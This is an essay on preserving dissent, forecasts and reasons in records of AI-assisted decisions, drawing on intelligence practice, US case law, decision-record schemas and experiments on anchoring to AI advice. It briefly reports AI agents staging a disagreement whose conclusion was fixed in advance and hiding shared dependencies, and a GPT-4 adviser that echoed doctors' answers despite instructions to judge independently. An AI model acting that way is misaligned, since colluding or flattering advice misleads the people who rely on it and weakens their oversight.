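# Preserving dissent and regret in records of AI-assisted institutional decisions

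## What decision records are for, and how doubt disappears from them

A decision record is one or more documents that state what an institution decided, who decided it, why, and with what reservations. Examples include board minutes, a judge's written reasons and a hospital committee's note on a treatment plan. Many institutions now make AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system advises, summarises, drafts or reviews, but people or a body remain responsible.

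Decision records are used for oversight and for learning. Regulators, courts and new boards read them to judge a decision and the people who took it, while the institution itself reviews them in the hope of making better judgements. An overseer mostly needs to see authority, evidence and procedure. Someone trying to learn also wants details that procedure may not have required, such as that the finance director thought the forecast too optimistic, or that nobody had checked a figure the whole decision depended on. The same record usually has to serve both purposes, and the people who write it know this. A committee member who expects the minutes to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to leave hesitation out of them.

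Gao (2026), in *AI And Institutional Alzheimers*, imagines an investment committee that uses an AI system to assemble data, run scenarios and recommend a course, which the committee approves with changes. The firm stores the prompts, timestamps the outputs and transcribes the meeting. Six months later, one assumption has proved wrong, the chief investment officer has left and a newer model has replaced the old one. A regulator asks who decided, how the conclusion became binding, which dissent the committee overruled, and whether anyone can reopen the judgement "without inventing a new history", but the firm's logs don't contain adequate answers.

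Gao argues that a log of the AI's work can record a recommendation but ends before the committee makes its decision. Suppose the committee rejected a minority view because the firm's approved risk model contradicted it, and the firm later withdrew that model. The committee could reconsider the minority view only if it had kept the rejected alternative, the evidence for it, and a note that the decision depended on the model. The example is invented, and the essay doesn't estimate how often real committees fail this way, but it shows why keeping more data doesn't necessarily help.

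### Dissent, hindsight and regret

Dissent here means disagreement with a decision, the reasons for it or the confidence placed in it, stated by someone who took part in making it. Suppose two colleagues are driving to an airport, and one wants to take the motorway. The other dissents from the decision if he objects that the motorway has had roadworks all week and prefers the coast road. If he instead accepts the motorway but says the promised forty minutes is far too optimistic, he dissents from the confidence. This second kind of dissent is more easily left out of a record because the decision itself was unanimous.

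They take the motorway, a lorry overturns and they miss the flight. By evening both travellers feel they had seen the jam coming. This is hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what people could know when they made it. A manager shows outcome bias by calling the choice careless because they missed the flight, without asking what the traffic report showed at departure. So does a drinker who drives home, arrives safely and concludes that driving was reasonable.

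Two senses of regret, both narrower than the everyday one, are useful for judging decisions. Ex post regret is how much better the best available option would have turned out than the one chosen. If the coast road was clear, the travellers' ex post regret is everything they lost by missing the flight. Ex ante regret is how much better the best option looked than the one chosen, given the information available at the time. If the morning's reports gave the motorway, which they took, a 95 per cent chance of getting them there in time and the coast road 90 per cent, their ex ante regret is zero, even though they missed the flight. If the figures were reversed, their ex ante regret is the five percentage points by which their choice lowered their chance of catching the flight, whether or not they caught it.

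To work out ex ante regret afterwards, a reader needs to know what the reports showed when the decision was made. That requires a contemporaneous record, written before anyone knew the outcome. Memory is a poor substitute because hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments since the 1970s, distorts people's memories of how things looked before the outcome.

A record also needs fidelity, which means that what it says about the decision must be true, including people's real reasons for making it. If the driver chose the motorway because it passed a favourite café, a note that gives journey times as the reason lacks fidelity, even if the times are correct. The risk grows with each derived record, meaning a summary, briefing or public version made from a fuller one. "Motorway closed, flight missed" would be enough for an expenses claim, but it leaves out the colleague's objection.

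### Minority reports, journals and reviews

Three older practices are meant to keep doubt on record or recover it later. A minority report is a written dissent kept with the majority's conclusion. In American intelligence it is often a footnote. When several agencies issue a joint assessment, one that rejects a passage can "take a footnote" and state its own view there. After the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 reform law required safeguards for the integrity of analysis, and formal standards followed, as the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, recounts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, requires analysts to explain the uncertainty behind major judgements, assess plausible alternatives and tell readers about significant differences of judgement.

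A dissenting footnote records which agency disagreed, but often not why. Carlin (2005), in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, explains that a good dissent should read "No, Y because", but that lack of space reduces many to "No, not X". Carlin, who spent more than a decade as a division chief in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had a reputation for footnoting more than any other agency, also describes ways that doubt disappears without leaving a trace in the document. Senior officials lose their nerve over a footnote that their analysts would happily have added. Agencies that share a doubt stay silent and hope the State Department will voice it. Carlin also strongly hints that drafters sometimes change the main text late on, so that a footnote looks pointless although the dispute remains unsettled. This account rests on personal experience and gives no figures,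 but if it is right, a reader who finds a single footnote cannot conclude that only one agency had doubts.

A decision journal is a dated note of a decision, its reasons and its expected results, written in advance and checked later. The management writer Peter Drucker popularised a simple form of it. In Harvard Business Review's *Managing Oneself* (1999), he advised readers to "write down what you expect will happen" at every key decision and compare it with the result nine or twelve months later. In a passage that appears in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, he credited the habit to Jesuit priests and Calvinist pastors and reported following it for 50 years. A journal records the expectation before the outcome can colour it, which neither minutes nor memory reliably do. But Drucker wanted to discover personal strengths and weaknesses, so his method records only one person's view.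 A chair's private note will not show that three other members expected something different, and someone who writes down only the expected result will have no reasons to examine if it doesn't happen.

An after-action review, by contrast, is a structured discussion held after the event, in which a team compares what it intended with what happened and asks why the two differed. The US Army made it a routine part of training. The review can reveal things no minute-taker would have caught, such as an order that arrived late or an instruction that two people understood differently. Its weakness is that the participants already know the outcome. Unless somebody brings the record made at the time, they rely on their memory of what they intended, and earlier doubts look either prophetic or silly.

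Reviews can also lose their value when they become routine. From 1955, the officials who prepared America's national intelligence estimates had to write a "post-mortem" with each one, listing the gaps in their knowledge. They wrote 78 in 1957 and 1958. The lists began to repeat themselves, mostly naming well-known gaps that almost nobody could fill, and the officials were relieved when they no longer had to write post-mortems.

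### Where AI enters the record

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, the American foreign intelligence service, disclosed that the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report. Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no humans were involved in the writing. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the Washington nonprofit that hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted" in its event summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. In Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a technologist who heard Ellis speak presented it as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs spies. If so, it may have reported what sources had supplied and not been a finished assessment, where disagreement among analysts would matter more.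 None of these accounts gives the report's subject or names anyone who checked it, so an outsider cannot tell whether any analyst was in a position to object.

The CIA plans to use AI for much more than one report. Ellis said that all of the agency's analytic platforms will have AI "coworkers" within two years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that these will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the profession's standards, and that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Ellis added that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026) reports similar comments in June from John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, who said it would take "smart risks" with AI and correct course as it went, while people went on making the choices.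 It is hard to correct course without a record of where the earlier judgement went wrong.

In decisions like these, AI can advise beforehand, take notes or draft the record as the decision is written down, and review the decision once the outcome is known. Doubt can be lost at each stage in a different way.

An AI adviser can prevent doubt from forming. A researcher at the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' college, made this case in June 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more material, but generative AI proposes hypotheses, summaries and whole narratives. It therefore affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before there is a draft to dispute. Because its prose sounds authoritative, analysts short of time may accept it without much scrutiny. The researcher worries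 that this draws them towards the mainstream interpretation, although their professional standards call for alternatives. Younger analysts may also lose some of the discussions with mentors that teach them to judge for themselves. If this is correct, an honest record would show agreement because nobody had thought of the contrary view.

The essay recommends that analysts mark which contributions came from AI and describe the prompts behind them, and that agencies guarantee room for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. It also proposes combining several models with human judgement, teaching analysts how models fail, and using audit logs and after-action reviews to find out when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. The essay relies on argument and does not compare the range of hypotheses that analysts produce with and without AI. Such a comparison could show that AI narrows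 the range or widens it, since analysts can also ask a model for interpretations that colleagues have neglected.

American agencies have begun to adopt one proposal, labelling AI-generated material. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* reported that a standard ODNI issued in December 2024 covers how officers should cite such material. A citation identifies the source of a passage, but it doesn't show whether a model's first framing of the question steered the passages a human wrote. Another proposal, using several models, offers less protection than it seems to if the models share weaknesses. Gao warns that AI agents can imitate one another, hide common dependencies and stage a disagreement whose conclusion was fixed in advance.

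When an AI drafts the record, doubts that people raised can get lost in the writing. Imagine that two of seven committee members say a supplier's accounts are out of date and that they would rather wait a month. An AI note-taker turns this into "The committee discussed the supplier's financial position and approved the contract." The sentence is accurate but leaves out the objection, the reason for it and the alternative, and members skimming the draft a week later may not notice. A tool that edits for clarity could also cut a hedge that an analyst had insisted on. Checking drafts against the analytic standards, which Ellis also mentioned, should help preserve doubt, since those standards require uncertainty and alternatives to appear.

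Human drafters were losing this material long before AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, points out that rejected hypotheses and judgements about biased sources have rarely accompanied the finished report. The practitioners blame the labour of recording them and think AI can remove it. Analysts could log each judgement as they form it, leave it unrevised, and score it once the outcome is known. This is a serious answer to the fear that AI will leave less in the record. However, its proponents have a product to defend, and they concede that they have not yet shown that the method works over a long period.

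The reviewer comes last and has only what the others recorded. An AI system that reads the supplier file a year later will find a unanimous approval and cannot tell that two members wanted to wait. If the supplier has since gone bankrupt, the file will probably include that fact, which can bias the system's verdict on the original choice just as it biases a human reader's. The institution cannot rely on asking the AI adviser to explain its old recommendation. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief warn that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. The institution may also be using a different model by then.

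These roles can also shift without anyone announcing it. An assistant that began by summarising applications may end up deciding which of them the committee sees. Gao argues that moving a model from adviser to gatekeeper can change the decision procedure even when the screen looks the same, so a record that notes only that "AI was used" omits what the AI was doing and who could still disagree with it, both of which a later reader needs to know.

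## Deciding what the record must contain

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they touched on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and other subjects that the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, of the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, then looked for more DEI-related grants among those staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to reply in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and its explanation mentioned plastics, officials and waste but not diversity.

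In the resulting federal case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) drew this account from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. She ruled the cancellations unlawful because they violated constitutional rights and DOGE had no authority to make them, not because of poor record-keeping. But someone who had only the spreadsheets would find a one-line reason for each of ChatGPT's verdicts, without learning how it interpreted DEI or why its answer outweighed the staff's. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry on the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the judge also dismissed the suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's and not the agency's. A record that named the person who adopted each AI answer would have left less room for that defence.

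### Five formats

The format of a record affects what it preserves and how easily a reader can find it. The imagined committee approved a supplier's contract although two of its seven members wanted to wait a month for newer accounts. A transcript would keep the two members' exact words, but a reader might need an hour to find them and still couldn't tell whether the other five had settled the matter by email beforehand. Minutes are much quicker to read and usually list who was present and what they resolved, but they can easily omit the reason for waiting, as the AI note-taker's version did.

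A statement of reasons explains a decision to the people it affects. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms that restrict a user's content to send the user a statement with the facts, the rule and the ways to seek redress. This format preserves the official grounds well, but because it presents the institution's position, it has no natural place for an argument that the majority rejected.

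Software teams use architecture decision records, short notes that give the context of a design choice, the decision, its status and its consequences. A team that changes its mind keeps the old note and marks it as superseded, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history. In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate record for teams that write code with AI agents, which also keeps rejected proposals. In their example, someone later asks to "restore callbacks", messages a program sends when it finishes a task. The current specification shows that the software doesn't use callbacks, but not whether the team rejected them or just left them out. Ten people who tried the system reported understanding changes faster. But when the researchers compared three ways of presenting the changes, scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little room to show that any of them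 led to better decisions.

Issue-based argument maps, which date from around 1970, set out each issue, the positions people took and the arguments for and against them. They suit dissent best, since "wait a month" would appear beside "sign now", along with the argument for waiting. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that both the maps and the software notes lack a place for the authority that settled the matter, the limits of the result and how to challenge it. A committee can combine formats by writing a short decision record that cites the transcript, the map and the documents, so most readers need only the first two pages.

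### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, starts from the problem that people read official results too broadly. They take an "accepted" dataset label to be true, or a "released" photograph to be cleared for any use. A decision record is sufficient, on Brandes's definition, if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

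- explain why the institution decided as it did;
- bound the decision, meaning tell what people may rely on it for;
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible;
- challenge it.

Brandes argues from these four uses that a record should answer ten questions. To defend each question, Brandes imagines a record that answers only the other nine. The question belongs on the list if a reader could no longer use the record in one of the four ways.

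| Question | Needed to | What goes wrong without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Nobody knows what the committee said yes to |
| 2. Why was it not already settled? | explain, bound | A close call looks like a formality |
| 3. On what material was it decided? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The reader never finds the outdated accounts |
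| 4. Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | A committee's approval looks the same as a software default |
| 5. Under which rule, applied how? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Nobody can repeat the reasoning or fault it |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | all four | A trial order passes for a permanent contract |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | bound | Approval passes for proof that the supplier is solvent |
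| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | bound, challenge | The approval lapses and nobody notices |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive it, and which parts not? | re-derive | A judgement passes for a calculation |
| 10. On what grounds and where can it be challenged? | challenge | Someone has an objection and nowhere to send it |

The removal test is an argument, and nobody has yet measured whether readers with such a record do these things better than readers with ordinary minutes. Brandes also accepts that someone else could divide the list differently.

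Brandes also separates four properties that are easy to confuse. Conformance covers what software can check from the record alone, such as whether every required field has an entry. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means the record matches what happened, and checking it requires evidence from outside the record. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but it can describe a wrong decision.

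One of Brandes's invented cases shows why fidelity matters so much for dissent. Two of three people labelling a dataset item agreed, the third disagreed, and an AI system suggested the same label as the third. A reviewer settled the matter. Brandes then wrote a false version of the record that showed all three people and the AI agreeing, left out the remaining doubt and called the decision unanimous. This version passed every automated check and read as adequate. Only a comparison with the labelling platform's log would expose it, so an institution that cares about dissent needs at least one record that the decider did not write.

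In another invented case, the record was honest but the decision was wrong. A change was made before a clinical trial began, but software applied a rule for changes made after the start. The record listed both dates, so a careful reader could find the mistake and see where to report it.

### What the tests found

The format that Brandes tested is a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a record must have and the kinds of value they may hold. Brandes produced 164 variants of three invented records, giving each variant a single defect. The schema check caught all 51 variants that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, lacked details specific to their domain or contradicted themselves, for instance by relying on evidence they did not list. The schema even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further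 checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed them to catch those defects, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on mistakes in real records.

A fairer trial used a format that someone else had designed, in which platforms file their statements of reasons in a public EU database. Its fields fully cover four of the questions: the material considered, who decided, the rule and the resulting status. They partly cover two: what was asserted and what the restriction does not establish. Four have no field at all: why the matter was open, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it. The law requires the notice sent to the user to include redress information, but the public database has no field for it, so the derived record loses something its source should contain.

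Brandes then read 25 real statements from 25 platforms to see whether free text filled the gaps. Only two had free text that touched on any of the four missing questions. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which hints at doubt, and the other told a host what to update to get a listing back. The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 statements had no free text explaining this, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts, and people could just as easily enter "none" in a compulsory field for dissent.

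These figures call for caution because one person wrote the schema, the invented records, the checks and the defects. A language model graded the real statements and Brandes checked its grades, but nobody independent repeated the work, and the stricter reading arose only after coding had begun. The 25 statements came from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and 23 of them were from a single day. The ten questions make a good checklist because the argument for each is sound, but percentages computed from the results would mean little.

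### Records from before the decision

Many choices that shape an AI-assisted decision are made before the decision itself. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore covers the whole process in four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. At each stage, the institution identifies who may have to answer to whom and keeps the records that audience will need. These records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

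At commissioning, the record might include the system's purpose, the board minutes that approved it, the risk assessment and the supplier's contract. For model building, it includes where the data came from, which proxies the developers used for things they could not measure, and which options they rejected. Once the system is in use, the institution keeps inputs and outputs, what staff saw on screen and what followed from the decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what people actually do, because daily practice drifts from the manual. Investigators then document their audits and what they disclosed. If anyone had applied this method to the NEH grants, the first entry would have had to state the purpose of the ChatGPT exercise, and probably what DEI meant.

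Cobbe and colleagues argue that recording everything backfires, because investigators are overwhelmed with material, storage becomes expensive and a large store of personal information invites leaks and surveillance. Their framework doesn't specify a format for the records. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, finds the same gap in regulations, which prescribe what to record but provide no data model for it, and proposes one for automated systems. Brandes's questions fill part of this gap for a single decision. An institution could sensibly keep one file on how it chose and set up its AI system, and cite that file in each decision record.

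### Reasons given at the time

Cobbe and colleagues take their approach from English administrative law, under which judges mostly examine how a public body reached its decision, and public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. American courts rely much more on stated reasons. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, they judge an agency's order on the grounds that the record discloses as its basis. Frankfurter (1943), who wrote the opinion, added that the record could disclose those grounds in any style, as long as they could support the order and the agency had really acted on them.

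The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in 2020 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to people who had come to the country as children. Her reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in her explanation, her successor added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy grounds for ending it. The Court refused to consider these additions. The department could explain Duke's original reason more fully or take a new decision for new reasons, but it could not add new reasons to the old decision.

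The Court then found the original decision arbitrary, partly because Duke's memorandum never discussed keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits. The government replied that the two belonged together. The Court answered that this might be true, but that a good reason for rejecting an option does not show that anyone considered it at the time.

Justice Kavanaugh objected that requiring a new decision was an empty formality. The history of *Chenery* lends this some support. The agency reconsidered, changed its reasoning and reached the same result, as Justice Murphy recounted in the Court's second opinion on the case, in 1947, and the Court let that result stand. The majority in 2020 gave three reasons for the requirement. It lets the public respond to an agency's real reasons in good time, gives some assurance that those reasons are not just convenient positions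 for a lawsuit, and spares courts from having to review reasons that keep changing.

The rule does not apply to every public body. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may uphold a judgment the lower court reached for the wrong reasons. The rule does not cover company boards or hospital committees either, but some of its reasoning applies to them. A patient appealing a committee's refusal needs the stated reasons to stay fixed as much as a litigant does, and has the same cause to distrust a reason that first appears after the complaint.

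The courtroom rule against later explanations is less suited to a review whose purpose is learning, because such a review doesn't have to uphold or cancel a decision. A member's later admission that the committee was mainly worried about the press may be the only evidence of the true reason, and excluding it would leave an inaccurate record uncorrected. A strict rule might also encourage committees to list every respectable reason, including some that persuaded nobody. Outside the courtroom, it makes more sense to accept later explanations in a separate, dated document and leave the original record unchanged.

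### Room for dissent, forecasts and outcomes

Brandes's questions allow a record to include dissent but don't require it. A record can give dissent as part of why the matter was open, which also helps readers judge how firmly to rely on the result. It can also list dissent as evidence, as the invented labelling record does with the minority vote. But the supplier committee could write that the question was open because the accounts were old, answer the other nine questions, and never mention that two members wanted to wait.

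A rule of the FDA, the US regulator of food and medicines, requires the file on every significant decision to reveal significant differences of opinion and how they were resolved. Employees who work on a matter may add signed memoranda of their own views. Nobody may alter or remove a finished document, so additions go in new ones. The drug centre's manual, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), calls for a memorandum from the decision-maker that covers the key issues, the reasons for the decision and how differing opinions were treated. It defines "alignment" as support for a decision, which can include support from people who recommended something else. A record that reports only full alignment may therefore conceal a disagreement.

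The questions cover forecasts less well than dissent. The closest is the one about what must stay true, but it concerns the conditions for a decision to remain valid, and the supplier's contract can remain valid while the service turns out badly. No question covers which other options the committee considered and how good they looked, and without that information nobody can later work out ex ante regret. These omissions make sense because all four of Brandes's uses serve people who want to understand or contest a decision. Adding a fifth use, learning from the decision, makes expectations and rejected options pass the removal test too.

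Outcomes belong in a separate record linked to the original. Brandes's checks help guard against hindsight by rejecting evidence dated after the decision, as well as records created more than 24 hours after it unless the institution sets a different limit. *Decision Records* (B, 2026), a draft technical standard for automated systems, similarly separates a statement of what should happen, a record signed at the moment of decision and a later record of how things stand.

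### A template

The template below keeps Brandes's ten questions and adds fields for options, the AI's role, dissent, forecasts, authorship and later events. Nobody has tested this combination. The template suits decisions that required judgement and that people who weren't present will rely on, while a routine event needs only a log entry. The right-hand column continues the invented supplier case.

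| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The exact question, and who raised it | Procurement proposes a two-year contract |
| Why it was open | The doubt, conflict or gap that called for judgement | The latest accounts are 14 months old |
| Options | Every serious option, including rejected ones, and how each looked | Sign now; wait a month; take the second bidder at 6% more |
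| Material | Documents and data considered, with dates and versions | Three bids, the accounts, a credit report |
| AI's part | System and version, instructions, what it saw and produced, who adopted or rejected the result | An assistant ranked the bids on price and delivery; nobody asked it about solvency; the committee adopted the ranking |
| Decider | The person or body, and the power they used | Committee of seven, under the purchasing rules |
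| Rule and reasons | The criterion, and the reasons that really carried the decision | Lowest qualifying bid; the current contract ends in three weeks |
| Decision and scope | What the decider approved, where it applies and for how long | Approved for two years, for this service only |
| Limits | What the decision does not establish | No finding that the supplier is financially sound |
| Conditions | What must stay true, and who watches it | New accounts by 30 June; finance checks them |
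| Dissent | Each dissenter's view and reason in their own words; whether it concerns the decision, the reasons or the confidence; the reply. If there was none, whom the chair asked | Two members would wait: "These figures are too old to bet a service on." Reply: a gap in service would cost more |
| Forecast | Expected result, probability and date to check it | Chance that the supplier completes the first year: five members 95%, two members 75% |
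| Repeatability | What another person could redo, and what rested on judgement | Anyone can rerun the ranking, but not the weighing of risks |
| Challenge | Accepted grounds, and where to send an objection | Losing bidders may write to the head of procurement within ten days |
| Author and time | Who wrote the record and when, and who checked it | The clerk, the same afternoon; both dissenters checked their entry |
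| Later: corrections and new reasons | A new signed and dated document, linked to the untouched original | In month three the chair adds that pressure from the service's users also weighed on the vote |
| Later: outcome and review | What happened, when the institution learned of it, and how it compares with the forecast | The supplier goes bankrupt in month eleven; the reviewers read the original record first |

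## Writing down forecasts, reasons and the AI's advice before the outcome

Members find it hard to fill in the forecast and AI fields of a decision record truthfully after the vote. By then they have heard one another and read the AI's advice, and a year later they may know the outcome. They therefore need to make notes before the vote, and the order in which they write them affects the content.

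### A vote that turns on one estimate

Imagine a five-member panel that must approve or refuse a programme. The members agree to value success at +10, failure at −40 and refusal at 0. If the chance of failure is *p*, the expected value of approval, meaning its average result weighted by probability, is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

This is zero when *p* is 0.20, so approval is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 0.20. Working alone, the members estimate that chance at 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.60. An AI adviser's estimate is 0.12, and no member changes their own after seeing it. The panel approves the programme by 4 votes to 1.

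| Estimate used | Chance of failure | Expected value of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 0.12 | +4.0 |
| Mean of the four who approved | 0.125 | +3.75 |
| Median of all five | 0.15 | +2.5 |
| Mean of all five | 0.22 | −1.0 |
| The dissenter's | 0.60 | −20.0 |

The median supports approval, while the mean supports refusal. The median would stay at 0.15 whether the dissenter wrote 0.16 or 0.99, but the mean exceeds 0.20 once the dissenter's figure exceeds 0.50. Neither average suits every case. If the dissenter misread a table, the panel should probably disregard the 0.60. But if the dissenter knows something the others missed, that the pilot sites had experienced staff and the new sites don't, even the mean may give this difference too little weight.

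Now suppose the minutes read "Risk judged low; approved 4–1." This fairly summarises the majority's view but omits the 0.60 estimate, on which the choice depends, and the reason for it. It also omits the threshold. A 15 per cent chance of failure is low enough here only because the loss from failure is just four times the gain from success. If the loss were ten times the gain, approval would be justified only below about 9 per cent, and all five members' estimates would be too high to justify it.

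### Estimates first, then the AI, then discussion

A panel can capture the missing information in four steps:

1. Each member, working alone, writes a probability for the same defined event, with reasons and any important gaps in what they know.
2. The clerk shows everyone the AI's advice and logs the model version, the prompt, the material the model received and its full output.
3. Each member confirms or revises the estimate in writing and explains any change, or any large remaining difference from the AI.
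4. The clerk collects the notes, and only then does the discussion start.

Writing down a first estimate alone, before seeing the AI's advice, protects it from anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and estimated again. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's recommendation, whether or not that improved their answer, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

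If the five panel members did the same, the dissenter's 0.60 would become 0.36 and the mean would fall from 0.22 to 0.17. The vote would still be 4 to 1, but approval would now have a positive expected value by the mean as well, at +1.5. A record of only the final figures would make the panel look much closer to agreement than it was before the AI's advice.

Members can also use the first note to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to only 7 per cent. A member who has no basis for an estimate should be able to say so, or give a wide range, before reading a confident answer from the AI.

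The AI's advice also needs to be protected from the members' influence, because an adviser that repeats the panel's opinion gives the panel false reassurance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, told a customised version of GPT-4 to analyse each medical case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when it had the doctor's answers, and 3 per cent when it didn't.

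A warning in the prompt may help, but it is hard to rely on. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), an AI judge's accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent when its input included misleading information about earlier scores, and a warning removed the estimated loss. But Everett and colleagues' instruction failed to keep their model independent. It is safer for the clerk to query the AI in a fresh session that contains none of the members' estimates.

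Comparing the second estimate with the first shows how the advice changed it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, could count changes of mind only among participants who had answered before seeing the AI's advice. Bad advice turned a right answer wrong in about 10 per cent of the cases where they received it, and good advice turned a wrong answer right in about 20 per cent. Nobody can separate these two effects for participants who saw the advice first, or for a panel that keeps only its final estimates.

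The clerk should collect the members' notes before anyone speaks. Once a respected colleague has said "about ten per cent", a member who had 60 per cent in mind may lower that figure or keep quiet.

### Does judging first lead to better decisions?

People tend to rely more on AI advice when they see it before other evidence. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, viewers of a television game show relied more on an algorithm's warnings about contestants when the warnings came before the video than after it. *First Impressions* (2026) found something similar with product ratings. AI summaries had more influence on shoppers who read them before other customers' reviews, but the reviews had the same influence whether they came first or second.

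Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even very experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

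To test whether judging first protects people from bad AI advice, Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom situations before seeing an AI's recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. For each situation, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the recommendation was misleading, those who judged first got both right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. They also copied the whole misleading recommendation less often, in 26 per cent of cases compared with 47 per cent. When the recommendation was good, the two groups scored 65 and 66 per cent, too close to tell apart.

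The trial shows that judging first can limit the damage from bad advice, but not how often a real committee would benefit. Half of Yan's recommendations were deliberately wrong, far more than an institution would tolerate from a real adviser. A panel of experts set the right answers by consensus, and the trainees worked alone on written scenarios.

Experiments with doctors have produced conflicting results on whether it helps to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were most accurate when the advice came after their own diagnosis and least accurate without AI. Those who judged first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. Everett and colleagues found no such advantage among 70 clinicians, who scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first,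 a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the AI in the other group had seen the doctors' answers and often repeated them, so the trial doesn't show how well an independent second opinion would have worked.

Judging first can also make people less willing to follow the AI's advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one of their three experiments, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They followed the AI less often than participants who saw its answer alongside the photographs, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right.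 Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people changed their answers after AI advice, across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. People switched only 34 per cent of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and kept their answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The paper proposes instead that a person and an AI judge separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. Recombining the existing decisions in this way beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

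The gain depends on an accurate AI. The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The method still helped because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. It also took extra work, since between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset. The panel could use the same method for its one large disagreement by asking an outside expert to estimate the chance of failure without seeing either existing estimate (0.60 or 0.12).

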